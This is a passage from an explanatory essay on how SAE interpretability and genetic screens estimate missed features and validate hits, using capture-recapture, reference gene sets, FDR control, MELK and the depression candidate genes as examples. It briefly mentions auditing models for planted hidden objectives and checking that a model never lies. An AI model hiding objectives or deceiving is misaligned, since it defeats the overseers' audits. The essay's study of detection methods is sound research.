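This leads to two predictions about stability, which Peng and colleagues tested on two models that produce embeddings of whole texts. First, latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match of at least 0.7 in each of five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. Second, SAEs trained on different collections of texts should share the features that are common in both collections. In pairs of such SAEs, 26 to 59 percent of the directions matched. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the share that matched was mostly zero and never above 15 percent,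 so similar data alone don't explain the SAE matches.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Peng and colleagues match only decoder directions and study embeddings rather than single-token activations. The theorem also guarantees much less than they observed. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number it guarantees grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. The matches support the idea that SAEs find common features reliably, but they don't show that every matched latent is one of the network's basic units.

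### Are unshared latents errors?

Many of the latents that Paulo and Belrose found in only one run had sensible descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a test of how well the description predicted the latent's activations. The latent matched with it in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Latents like this suggest that each run misses patterns that another run would find. However, as the tests on random networks showed, a good description is weak evidence that the network uses the latent.

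Gerasimov and colleagues examined such latents by training 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a similar direction. About 52 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. The stable latents more often responded to phrases or meanings, such as expressions of purpose ("so as to"), while the unstable ones more often responded to letter sequences, such as "Tro" at the start of a word.

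The unstable latents also mattered less to the network. Because they were active less than half as often, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many of them as of the stable ones, but this still had a much smaller effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions. With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at around 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

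The geometry of the unstable latents suggests an explanation other than error. Their directions lie mostly in a lower-dimensional part of the activation space that is nearly the same in every run. Suppose a network uses three dimensions together, and one SAE describes them with three perpendicular directions. Another SAE could cover the same space with three different perpendicular directions. If one of the second SAE's directions lies midway between the first SAE's three, its similarity with each is 1/√3, or 0.58, so it counts as unshared. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 known directions lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but the latents for those 20 directions reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

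An unshared latent may thus be a rare feature that other runs missed, or one of many possible ways to divide up a space that all runs found. Capture–recapture suits only the first case. If we apply it anyway to two of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, which have 32,768 latents each and 42 percent in common, it gives an estimate of 32,768 / 0.42, or about 78,000 latents in all. But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in each had no match in any of the others. That makes roughly 9 × 0.35 × 32,768, or 103,000 latents that appeared only once, which is more than the estimated total. As in the example with easy and hard genes, the latents that are easiest to find inflate the overlap between two runs, so the estimate is too low.

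A version of Good's method fits this problem better, because each SAE contains many latents. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, estimate how many new items the next sample will contain by dividing the number of items seen in exactly one sample by the number of samples. For the nine SAEs this gives 103,000 / 9, or about 11,500 new latents in a tenth run, 35 percent of its dictionary. This estimate is rough because the method assumes that items appear independently, whereas latents in an SAE compete for a fixed number of places.

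Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this kind for SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues came closest when they pooled the latents of several runs and removed near-duplicates, but they used the pool to build a more stable SAE, not to estimate what was missing. A finite total may not exist. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents unique to one run fell slowly as they added runs, and that the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If that trend continues, every further run will add new latents and the accumulation curve will never flatten. We would expect this if some latents are arbitrary directions in a shared space. Their number would then depend on the similarity threshold as much as on the network.

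The lack of such an estimate matters most when a researcher fails to find something. A concept with no latent in one SAE trained on Pythia may have one in a second SAE, since 58 percent of the second SAE's latents have no match in the first. This is a problem for researchers who have hoped to list all of a model's features and so check, for example, that it will never lie.

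## Testing recovery of known answers

When an SAE has no latent for a concept, the network may lack the concept or the SAE may have missed it. Researchers can estimate how often a tool misses things by testing it on data that contains something they already know is there. In almost every screen, geneticists include positive controls, which should become hits, and negative controls, which should not. Text analysts and interpretability researchers have fewer known answers, so they often simulate data with answers they have chosen.

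### The Z′-factor

Many screens use plastic plates with 96 or 384 wells, each holding cells that have received a different treatment. Before starting, a laboratory needs to know whether its measurement can distinguish a well with an effect from a well without one. Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg (1999), in *A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation*, proposed a measure for this. The version that laboratories calculate from control wells is the Z′-factor:

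Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₊ + σ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

Here μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive controls, and μ₋ and σ₋ are those of the negative controls. Suppose a screen measures cell survival. The negative controls average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The positive controls, in which a gene the cells need is inactivated, average 20 with a standard deviation of 6. Then Z′ = 1 − 3 × 16/80 = 0.40. Three standard deviations below the negative mean is 70, and three above the positive mean is 38. The gap of 32 between these values is 40 percent of the distance between the means. Z′ is zero when the ranges within three standard deviations of each mean touch, and negative when they overlap.

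By the usual standard, an assay with a Z′ above 0.5 is very good and one above 0 is acceptable. The ICCB-Longwood Screening Facility at Harvard Medical School recommends a minimum of 0.5, and warns that real screens rarely reach the quality of pilot runs with controls. Birmingham, Selfors and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical methods for analysis of high-throughput RNA interference screens*, compared screens from the same facility and found that RNA interference screens often had a Z′ between 0 and 0.5. Measurements in RNA interference screens typically varied twice as much as those in drug screens. Even so, assays with a Z′ of zero or more had led to hits that held up later, provided the laboratory ran each plate two or three times.

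A high Z′ can also mislead, because it depends on the strength of the positive control. If the positive control in the example were a gene with a weaker effect, giving a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, Z′ would be 1 − 3 × 20/40 = −0.5. The assay would go from acceptable to unacceptable, although only the control had changed. Birmingham and colleagues therefore advise laboratories to choose positive controls about as strong as the hits they expect.

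### Reference sets of genes

One or two control genes can't show how many of the genome's 20,000 genes a screen classifies correctly. In *Measuring error rates in genomic perturbation screens*, Hart, Brown and colleagues (2014) therefore assembled large sets of known answers from 72 RNA interference screens of cancer cell lines. For the positive set, they searched half of the data for genes whose suppression slowed growth in nearly every screen, and kept 148 that healthy tissues and cell lines express at a steady level. Because nobody can prove that a gene is unnecessary in all circumstances, they chose for the negative set 927 genes that almost none of 33 tissues and cell lines express. Suppressing a gene that a cell has already switched off shouldn't affect the cell's growth.

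They used these sets to score the screens and kept the genes that came out as essential in at least half of the good screens. They then filtered again for steady expression and added genes from a second collection of screens, which gave them 360 core essential genes.

Hart and Moffat (2016), in *BAGEL*, describe software that uses the reference sets to score every other gene in a CRISPR screen. A typical screen has several guides per gene, and the software compares the change in each guide's abundance with the changes for guides against the reference genes. The score is a Bayes factor, here on a logarithmic scale:

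log₂ BF = Σᵢ [log₂ P(fcᵢ | essential) − log₂ P(fcᵢ | non-essential)]

fcᵢ is the change in abundance of guide i. Suppose three of a gene's four guides have dropped by an amount that is eight times as common for essential genes as for non-essential ones. Each adds log₂ 8 = 3. The fourth guide has hardly changed, which is four times as common for non-essential genes, so it adds −2. The total is 7. If about one gene in ten is essential, the prior odds are 1 to 9, or about −3.2 on this scale. The posterior log odds are then 3.8, a probability of about 93 percent.

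The positive reference set makes BAGEL more sensitive. Many guides against essential genes don't work, so a gene's overall effect can be small. MAGeCK, a competing program, tests only whether a gene's guides differ from what chance would produce. In four cell lines, MAGeCK reported an average of 674 genes at its own estimated false discovery rate (FDR) of 10 percent, while BAGEL found about 2,000 at 5 percent. The two programs ranked genes fairly similarly, so much of the gap comes from their different thresholds.

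### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, the analyst ranks all genes by score and counts the reference genes above each possible cutoff. Essential genes above it are true positives (TP), non-essential genes above it are false positives (FP), and essential genes below it are false negatives (FN). Two ratios summarise the result:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose 304 of the 360 essential genes and 16 of the 927 non-essential genes are above a cutoff. Precision is 304/320, or 95 percent, and recall is 304/360, or 84 percent. An analyst who wants an FDR of 5 percent would use this cutoff and count every unlabelled gene above it as a hit.

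However, the 5 percent FDR applies to the reference genes, 28 percent of which are essential. If a genome-wide screen covers 2,000 essential and 16,000 non-essential genes, the same cutoff would select about 1,690 of the essential genes and 276 of the others, giving an FDR of 14 percent. A cutoff from a reference set must therefore account for how common the targets are in the whole genome, which is why Hart's later work also requires a minimum posterior probability.

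The RNA interference screens varied widely in quality. Hart and colleagues scored each screen by the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, and 48 of 68 screens scored at least 0.75. The best 36 screens had an average false discovery rate of 13.8 percent, measured against the reference sets.

They checked this figure with a species accumulation curve, which tracks the total number of distinct hits as screens are added. False hits mostly differ from screen to screen, so the curve keeps rising even when no essential genes are left to find. Simulations matched the real curve best when they assumed about 1,025 essential genes and an FDR of 15 percent, close to the estimate from the reference sets. SAE researchers also find new latents with each training run, but they have no comparable reference set to show how many of those latents are errors.

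In one early CRISPR screen, 805 genes scored above every non-essential reference gene. They included 47 percent of the essential reference genes, which suggests around 1,700 essential genes in total. To compare error rates with RNA interference, Hart and colleagues counted the hits that were barely expressed in the cells. With about 660 hits, the CRISPR screen had less than a tenth of the background error rate of four RNA interference screens. With twice as many hits, its error rate was still slightly lower than theirs. This was a single CRISPR screen, and the expression data came from another study.

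### Errors in the controls

The reference sets came from RNA interference screens, so they could contain that method's errors. If an RNA molecule designed to suppress a nonessential gene also suppresses an essential one, the nonessential gene will look essential in every screen that uses the molecule. Hart, Tong and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation and Design of Genome-Wide CRISPR/SpCas9 Knockout Screens*, used 12 CRISPR screens to build a new set of 684 essential genes, which includes only 183 of the original 360.

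Some of the missing 177 genes are probably essential, including more than 20 for parts of the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. It is hard to design specific guides for these genes. But all 12 CRISPR screens had adequately tested 131 of the 177, and 26 of these were never a hit and another 24 were hits in three screens or fewer. Using a second technology thus exposed likely errors that more screens of the first kind might have repeated.

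Negative controls can also mislead. Hart, Tong and colleagues compared about 1,000 non-targeting guides, which match no place in the genome, with guides that cut non-essential genes. Cells with non-targeting guides grew slightly better, probably because cutting DNA slows growth a little wherever the cut falls. An analyst who used only non-targeting guides as controls could mistake this slowdown for the effect of losing a gene, so Hart, Tong and colleagues recommend guides against non-essential genes instead.

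The problem doesn't arise in the same way in CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which silences genes without cutting them. *Compact and highly active next-generation libraries for CRISPR-mediated gene repression and activation* describes a CRISPRi screen with artificial "genes" made from random sets of ten non-targeting guides. Fewer than 0.21 percent of these scored as hits. At that rate, 18,000 inactive genes would produce fewer than 40 false hits.

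### Simulated documents and planted clusters

Nobody has a list of the topics that a newspaper archive really contains, but a researcher can generate documents from known topics. In 2004, Thomas Griffiths and Mark Steyvers arranged a vocabulary of 25 words in a five-by-five grid and defined ten topics, each consisting of the words in one row or column. Every document mixed several topics, so its word counts formed overlapping bars on the grid. When they fitted LDA to these documents, it recovered the ten original topics.

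This shows that the fitting algorithm works, but LDA had a large advantage because the documents were generated by the random procedure it assumes. Later simulations varied the difficulty. Hanyu Shi, Martin Gerlach and colleagues recorded which planted topic each word came from and compared it with the topic a fitted model assigned to that word. In 2019 they reported that the models failed to detect the planted structure when it was weak enough.

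With planted clusters, an analyst can also calculate the best possible score. The table shows this score for two round Gaussian clusters of equal size, obtained by assigning each object to the nearer true centre.

| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Objects assigned correctly | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.15 |

An algorithm that scores 0.45 when the groups are two standard deviations apart is therefore close to the best possible. With real labels, the analyst couldn't tell whether such a score came from a poor algorithm or overlapping groups. But the choice of what to plant can determine which method scores best, as when Arbelaitz and colleagues planted round clusters and the silhouette did best.

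### Synthetic activations with a known dictionary

Besides their SAEs with frozen parts, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions fᵢ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

x = Σᵢ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. On average, 20 features were active at a time. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real network. To measure recovery, they took the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest direction in the SAE. Even the closest of 3,200 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.35.

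When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent, so the activations contained enough information to identify the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves fewer ways to reconstruct the data with the wrong directions.

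In a more realistic version, the most common feature was active on about 6 percent of inputs and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages count every feature equally. With the frequencies in this simulation, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all activations, and the most common 43 percent account for almost 99 percent. An SAE that recovered only the most common 43 percent would miss more than half of the features but only about 1 percent of activations. That may be good enough for describing typical text, but it is a serious weakness in a tool for finding rare behaviour.

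The simulation assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, as SAEs do, so SAEs have the same kind of advantage as LDA had with the bars. A failure here is therefore more informative than a success would be. But real features may be easier to find than random ones. The artificial features occur independently and have unrelated directions, while related concepts in a language model tend to appear together and have similar directions. On Chanin's artificial activations, trained SAEs matched the known directions considerably better than most of the SAEs in this simulation did.

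### Networks that play board games

A network trained on a board game has more realistic activations, and the rules of the game still determine the right answers. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board. A classifier could predict the contents of each square from the model's activations, so the model had evidently learned to keep track of the board.

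Adam Karvonen and colleagues used such networks to evaluate SAEs in 2024. They trained SAEs on models that had learned chess or Othello and listed facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Their coverage score takes the latent that best detects each fact and averages the F1 scores of these latents. Their board reconstruction score measures how much of the board can be reconstructed using only latents that are active almost only when a particular fact is true. SAEs on trained networks did much better than SAEs on networks with random weights, but worse than linear classifiers trained with labels. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs had separated only part of it into single latents.

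A low score doesn't always mean that an SAE has failed, because the researchers' list may not match the concepts the network uses. In Li's study, simple linear classifiers did poorly at telling black discs from white ones. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in 2023 that such classifiers worked well when the categories were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. An SAE that found these concepts would have failed a test based on colour. Board facts are also not very sparse. After 40 moves in Othello there are 44 discs on the board, so an SAE with one latent per disc would need 44 active latents for the board alone.

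Researchers can also know a network's internal states by programming them. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The programmer knows every variable, but the resulting networks are much tidier than trained ones. Karvonen and several colleagues from the board-game study later built SAEBench for ordinary language models. The exact internal states of these models are unknown, so the team had to return to labelled concepts and indirect scores.

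### Rediscovering withheld concepts

Researchers can also hide known concepts from the tool and check whether it finds them. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on its activations for small patches of ordinary photographs. They then looked for the latent that best matched each type of object, such as persons or toilets, that people had marked in a second collection of photographs.

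The table compares SAEs with three older methods that also work without labels. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation describes each activation as a sum of parts with non-negative weights. The Matryoshka TopK SAE learns several nested dictionaries at once, so the smallest has to capture the most general patterns. Average precision is 1 if the patches that show an object all rank above the rest. An object type counts as found if its best candidate has an average precision of at least 0.3.

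| Method | Mean average precision | Object types found |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.03 | 3% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.09 | 8% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.09 | 8% |
| SAE with sparsity penalty | 0.22 | 26% |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 0.39 | 58% |

Here, unlike in the probing tests, the competing methods were not given the concept in advance either. The SAEs had far more candidates than the 256 components of principal component analysis, and so more chances of a good match. But k-means had 16,384 clusters and came last. On the purity of each candidate's 16 strongest patches, k-means scored 0.80 against 0.75 for the ordinary SAE. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would not have noticed that the k-means clusters missed most of each object.

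Beattie and colleagues next trained SAEs on 56,300 fish images and tested them on ten body parts that biologists had marked in other images. For seven of the ten parts, at least one latent identified the part with an average precision of at least 0.3. Parts that covered more patches were easier to find, as in the synthetic activations.

In these two experiments, the researchers used labels to pick the best latent. The results show that a matching latent exists among thousands, but not that a biologist without labels would come across it. A third experiment addressed this with *Heliconius* butterflies, where two species have evolved nearly identical wings. Beattie and colleagues ranked latents by how well their strongest activation in each image separated the two species:

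selectivity = 2 × |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images. U/(n₁n₂) is the chance that a random image of one species activates the latent more strongly than a random image of the other. If it is 0.9, selectivity is 0.8. For each of three pairs of lookalike subspecies, an expert examined the five highest-ranked latents. The top one always corresponded to a trait that biologists already use to tell the butterflies apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing, and so did at least three of the five.

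The expert who judged the latents was one of the researchers and knew which traits to expect. Nobody examined lower-ranked latents in the same way, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped. Beattie and colleagues present the work as a test of the instrument and leave discovering unknown traits to future studies.

### Do unknown targets resemble known ones?

All these tests rest on the assumption that the unknown targets are about as strong and as common as the known ones. Suppose an SAE finds 90 percent of common features and 10 percent of rare ones. If 80 percent of the test features are common and the rest are rare, it will find 74 percent of the test features. If only 20 percent of the features a researcher hopes to discover are common, it will find 26 percent of those.

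Geneticists can defend the assumption fairly well. They have a nearly complete list of human genes and give each about the same number of guides, so an unknown essential gene gets as many chances to show up as a known one. They can also vary the experiment's sensitivity. When Hart and Moffat compared early and late measurements of the same screens, the late ones added genes for energy production, whose loss seems to slow growth only slightly. Finally, geneticists can check new hits against independent evidence. For example, an essential gene should be active in the cells, and its counterpart in yeast or mice is more likely to be essential too.

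Even so, the assumption fails for some of the most interesting genes. The reference genes are needed in almost every cell, while cancer researchers are looking for genes that only certain tumours need. These are harder to detect, and a method that finds the reference genes very well may still do poorly on them. *Optimized whole-genome CRISPR interference screens identify ARID1A-dependent growth regulators* compares ordinary CRISPR with CRISPRi in the same types of cell. Both methods separated the reference sets almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 to 0.98 out of 1, but only about half of each method's hits were also hits with the other. Rosenbluh, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Complementary information derived from CRISPR Cas9 mediated gene deletion and suppression*, likewise found that both methods recovered over 90 percent of known essential genes, though CRISPRi produced false hits where two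 genes share a control region.

Interpretability researchers are in a weaker position because they don't have a list of a network's features, or even an estimate of how many there are. They can't give each feature an equal chance of appearing, since its frequency depends on the data. They also choose test concepts that people can name and label in large numbers, which favours common and obvious ones. If an SAE has no latent for such a concept, they may not know whether the network uses it. Tests in which auditors look for a hidden objective planted in a model may also favour obvious targets, because a planted objective may be stronger or more distinct than one that arises by itself.

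Reporting recovery separately for common and rare features, as Korznikov and Beattie did, makes the assumption easier to examine than reporting a single average. Researchers could go further by borrowing a method from chemistry, where analysts add a known amount of a substance to a real sample and check how much of it they measure. They could add artificial directions of varying strength and frequency to a language model's real activations, train an SAE on the result and find how weak or rare a direction can be before the SAE starts to miss it. They would still have to argue that the features they care about are strong and frequent enough for the SAE to recover.

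## Following up hits with independent experiments

Tests with known answers estimate how much a tool misses, but they don't show which of its new hits are right. To find out, researchers have to retest the hits with experiments that don't repeat the first experiment's errors. Geneticists follow a more or less fixed order, from cheap tests of many hits to expensive tests of a few.

### From primary hit to mechanism

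Suppose a laboratory uses RNA interference to look for genes that help cancer cells survive a drug. The work has five stages:

1. In the primary screen, the laboratory suppresses every gene in turn and keeps those that pass a threshold.
2. It retests these hits with the same RNA molecules and more replicates. Hits that came from random noise mostly disappear.
3. It targets each remaining gene with a second reagent, an RNA molecule that binds to another part of the gene's message. Two such molecules usually have different off-target effects, but both should show the effect of losing the gene.
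4. It runs an orthogonal assay, for example by disabling the gene itself with CRISPR instead of destroying its messages.
5. It studies the mechanism, meaning what the gene's protein does to protect the cell.

The laboratory can also attempt a rescue by giving the cells an altered copy of the gene that the RNA molecule can't recognise. If the cells survive the drug again, the loss of this gene probably caused the original effect.

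The later stages are necessary because real targets are rare. Suppose 100 of 20,000 genes matter for surviving the drug, and a screen with a threshold of p < 0.05 detects 80 of them, a power of 0.8. Five percent of the other 19,900 genes also pass, which adds 995 false hits, so only 80 of 1,075 hits, or 7 percent, are real. With a threshold of 0.001 at the same power, there are about 20 false hits, and 80 percent of the hits are real.

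The second figure assumes that power stays at 0.8. In the same experiment, a stricter threshold would reduce power to about 0.31, so the screen would find 31 real genes and 20 false ones. To bring power back to 0.8, the laboratory would need about 2.2 times as many replicates.

The hit rate shows almost none of this. At the looser threshold it is 5.4 percent, and it would be 5.0 percent if no gene mattered. The confirmation rate is more informative, but it depends on what the follow-up can detect. Suppose 100 of the 995 false hits come from off-target effects, which recur as reliably as real effects when the laboratory reuses the same RNA molecule. The table shows how many hits the follow-up confirms if every test has a power of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05.

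| Stage | Real hits | Off-target hits | Noise | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary screen | 80 | 100 | 895 | 7% |
| Retest | 64 | 80 | 45 | 34% |
| Then a second retest | 51 | 64 | 2 | 44% |
| Or a second reagent | 51 | 4 | 2 | 89% |

More retests with the same molecule would not raise the share of real hits above 44 percent, because real and off-target hits pass them equally often. The second reagent removes nearly all the off-target hits in one step. Either way, the laboratory has lost almost half of the 100 real genes, so a gene that dropped out may still matter.

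### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the usual method for choosing a threshold in 1995. If a laboratory tests m genes and accepts every p-value up to t, about m·t genes at most can pass by chance. If i genes pass, the expected share of false ones is therefore at most about m·t/i. The procedure finds the longest list of hits for which this share stays within a chosen FDR, called q:

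1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₁ to pₘ.
2. Find the largest i for which pᵢ ≤ i·q/m.
3. Declare the first i genes to be hits.

Suppose a laboratory tests ten genes with q = 0.10, and the p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.034, 0.038, 0.041, 0.20, 0.35, 0.52, 0.74 and 0.91. The limits are 0.01 for the first, 0.02 for the second, and so on. The fifth p-value is the largest one below its limit, so the first five genes are all hits, even though the third p-value is above its limit of 0.03. The stricter Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false hit to 10 percent. Under it, a gene is a hit only if its p-value is at most 0.10/10 = 0.01, so only the first two genes are hits.

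The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence between them, and it covers only false positives that arise by chance. An RNA molecule that kills cells by suppressing the wrong gene has a real effect on growth, so its small p-value is correct, and the procedure will report the intended gene as a hit. In the example above, a laboratory could control the FDR at 10 percent and still have more off-target hits than true ones.

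### The winner's curse

Hits also tend to look stronger than they are, because a weak effect passes the threshold mainly when noise has exaggerated it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. For example, if a gene's true effect equals the standard error of the measurement and the threshold is 1.96 standard errors, the gene passes only about 17 percent of the time. When it does, its estimated effect averages 2.5 times the true effect.

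A laboratory that believes the inflated estimate will calculate that an experiment of the same size has a 70 percent chance of confirming the hit, when the true chance is still 17 percent. The retest will probably fail, and the laboratory may wrongly discard a real gene. To avoid this, it should plan the retest for a smaller effect than the one it observed, and report the retest's power along with the result.

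### Candidate genes for depression

Before genome-wide studies became affordable, psychiatric geneticists tested a few genes that biological theory linked to an illness. For depression, the most popular was *SLC6A4*, the gene for a protein that transports the signalling molecule serotonin. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a literature search in 2013 returned more than 1,500 articles on genetic association and depression, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes. Of the 26 genes with pooled results from several studies, seven, including *SLC6A4*, were significant at p < 0.05, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

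In 2019 geneticists tested 18 of the genes most studied for depression in much larger samples, with between 62,138 and 443,264 people per analysis. They preregistered tests of the most studied variant in 16 of these genes. Only one variant reached significance, and only for current severity, one of eight measures of depression. Each copy lowered severity scores by 1.7%. No variant interacted significantly with trauma or hardship, although many earlier studies had reported such interactions. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. One of them, *DRD2*, was associated with diagnosis in one large sample but not in the other.

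Defenders of the candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. The team therefore simulated data in which half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports were assigned at random. Its samples would still have been large enough to detect effects that a study of 1,000 people has a 50% chance of finding. The team also found the expected effect of childhood trauma in the same data, where it raised the odds of depression by a factor of 1.66.

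Low power and selective publication can explain how so many studies went wrong. The strongest variant known from genome-wide studies at the time raises the odds of depression by only 4.4 percent, and a study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. In a review of 103 studies of interactions between candidate genes and the environment, the median sample was 345 people. In that review, 96 percent of novel findings were significant, compared with 27 percent of replication attempts. Pooling published results can't correct for unpublished null results.

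The 2019 team also tried to replicate the 16 strongest hits of a genome-wide study in a separate sample, and three passed. The median power of these tests was just 14 percent, and the team calculated that between two and seven should pass if all 16 were real, so three is what one would expect from real but very small effects. The candidate genes failed a much easier test, because their reported effects were large and the new study had over 99.99 percent power to detect them.

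The earlier researchers had chosen their genes because they seemed plausible, and those genes did no better than others. A latent whose description fits the researcher's theory may be just as tempting to believe in, and it needs the same independent test.

### MELK, a cancer target with 33 supporting papers

MELK is an enzyme that many tumours produce in large amounts. Settleman, Sawyers and Hunter (2018), in *Challenges in validating candidate therapeutic targets in cancer*, list 33 papers that presented it as a target for cancer drugs. In 23 of them, RNA interference against MELK slowed cancer cells in culture or tumours in mice. In 19, drugs that inhibit MELK had the same effect, and 15 of those papers used OTS167, which was in four clinical trials by 2017.

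In *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017) then disabled the gene itself. They used seven CRISPR guides against different parts of *MELK* and three control guides against a stretch of DNA that can be cut without harm. Melanoma cells doubled every 16.8 hours with the *MELK* guides and 16.9 hours with the control guides. Two breast cancer lines that were supposed to depend on MELK also grew normally.

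The cells might have adapted to the loss during the weeks it took to grow these populations. Lin and colleagues therefore also mixed edited and unedited cells and followed the share of edited ones from the start. As positive controls, they used guides against two genes that cells need to copy their DNA. In seven breast cancer lines, these guides reduced the share of edited cells 5-fold to 100-fold, which showed that the experiment could detect a loss of fitness. The *MELK* guides never reduced it more than 2.5-fold, and usually less than 2-fold, like the harmless guides.

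OTS167 worked equally well on cells without functioning MELK. In one breast cancer line, the concentration that halved growth was 10 nanomolar with the control guides and 11 with the *MELK* guides, so the drug must act on something else. Lin and colleagues also checked four large exploratory screens, two of which had used RNA interference. None had found MELK to be essential, which was the right result and one that dozens of focused studies had missed.

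RNA interference and a drug work by different mechanisms, so their agreement seemed like confirmation by an orthogonal assay. But nearly all of these studies measured growth or survival, and Settleman and colleagues point out that such measurements are especially vulnerable to off-target effects, since damage to any of many genes can slow a cell's growth. Both methods could therefore give the expected result for the wrong reason. An assay is orthogonal only if its likely errors would not produce the same result, and using a different technique does not ensure this.

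The large amounts of MELK in tumours also have a simpler explanation. *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity*, a later paper from the same laboratory, reports that the gene is most active where cells are dividing, but that cancers don't need it to grow. The CRISPR experiments refuted the claim that cancer cells need MELK under standard conditions, but MELK may still have a role in others. *The role of MELK in cancer*, a review, describes experiments in which breast cancer cells without MELK did well at normal density but formed far fewer colonies when they started out widely spaced.

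### Drug targets with genetic support

Every drug that enters human trials has worked in cells or animals, yet 51 percent of phase II trials between 2005 and 2015 missed their main objective, according to *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome*. Human genetics offers evidence from people, some of whom carry variants that make a gene more or less active, much as a drug would. If these people get a disease more or less often than others, the gene probably influences the disease.

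Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested how much this evidence is worth. They collected 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a database of drug development, and checked which pairs also had a genetic association between the gene and the same or a very similar disease. Their measure is relative success:

RS = P(success | genetic support) / P(success | no genetic support)

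Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first phase of human trials to an approved drug. The ratio was 3.7 for genes known to cause inherited diseases on their own. If 9 percent of programmes without genetic support succeed, then 23 percent of those with it do, so most supported programmes still fail.

Later work supports the result. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, rebuilt the analysis with their own software and got ratios of 2.63 to 2.82, depending on how they treated unfinished programmes. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* reports 2.76 with newer genetic data. But when Kostiuk and colleagues replaced both the genetic and the trial data with pooled public sources, the ratio fell to 1.52, mainly because of the trial data. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because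 broader lists of which drugs are for which diseases raised the base rate of success from 14 to 36 percent, and at that rate the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

Most of the genetic support for drug targets was discovered only after the drug programme had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore cautions that nobody knows how much it helps to choose targets by genetics from the start. However, King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that associations from inherited diseases predicted later successes.

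Despite these ratios, a typical genetic hit has not led to a drug. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues report that approved drugs target four of the 19 genes that cause inherited forms of the disease, or 21 percent. Approved drugs target one of the 217 genes known only from genome-wide association studies before 2020, and two of the 645 found since then, or 0.3 percent. The 0.3 percent is not a confirmation rate, because companies have taken only about 1 percent of all genetically supported gene-disease pairs into human trials and the rest have not been tested that way.

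Genome-wide studies also don't show which of several neighbouring genes is responsible for a hit. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* compared the simple rule of choosing the nearest gene with elaborate scoring methods. Across 445 diseases, the scoring methods were no better than the rule at predicting which genes would become targets of approved drugs.

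### Hypotheses from sparse autoencoders on held-out text

For SAEs, the closest counterpart to a screen with follow-up is hypothesis generation from labelled text. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with texts and an outcome, such as headlines and how often people clicked on them. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, without using the outcome.
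2. Predict the outcome from the latents with a regression whose penalty sets most weights to zero, and adjust the penalty until 20 latents remain.
3. Have a language model describe each of these latents from texts that activate it strongly and weakly. The description, for example "mentions being surprised or shocked", is the hypothesis.

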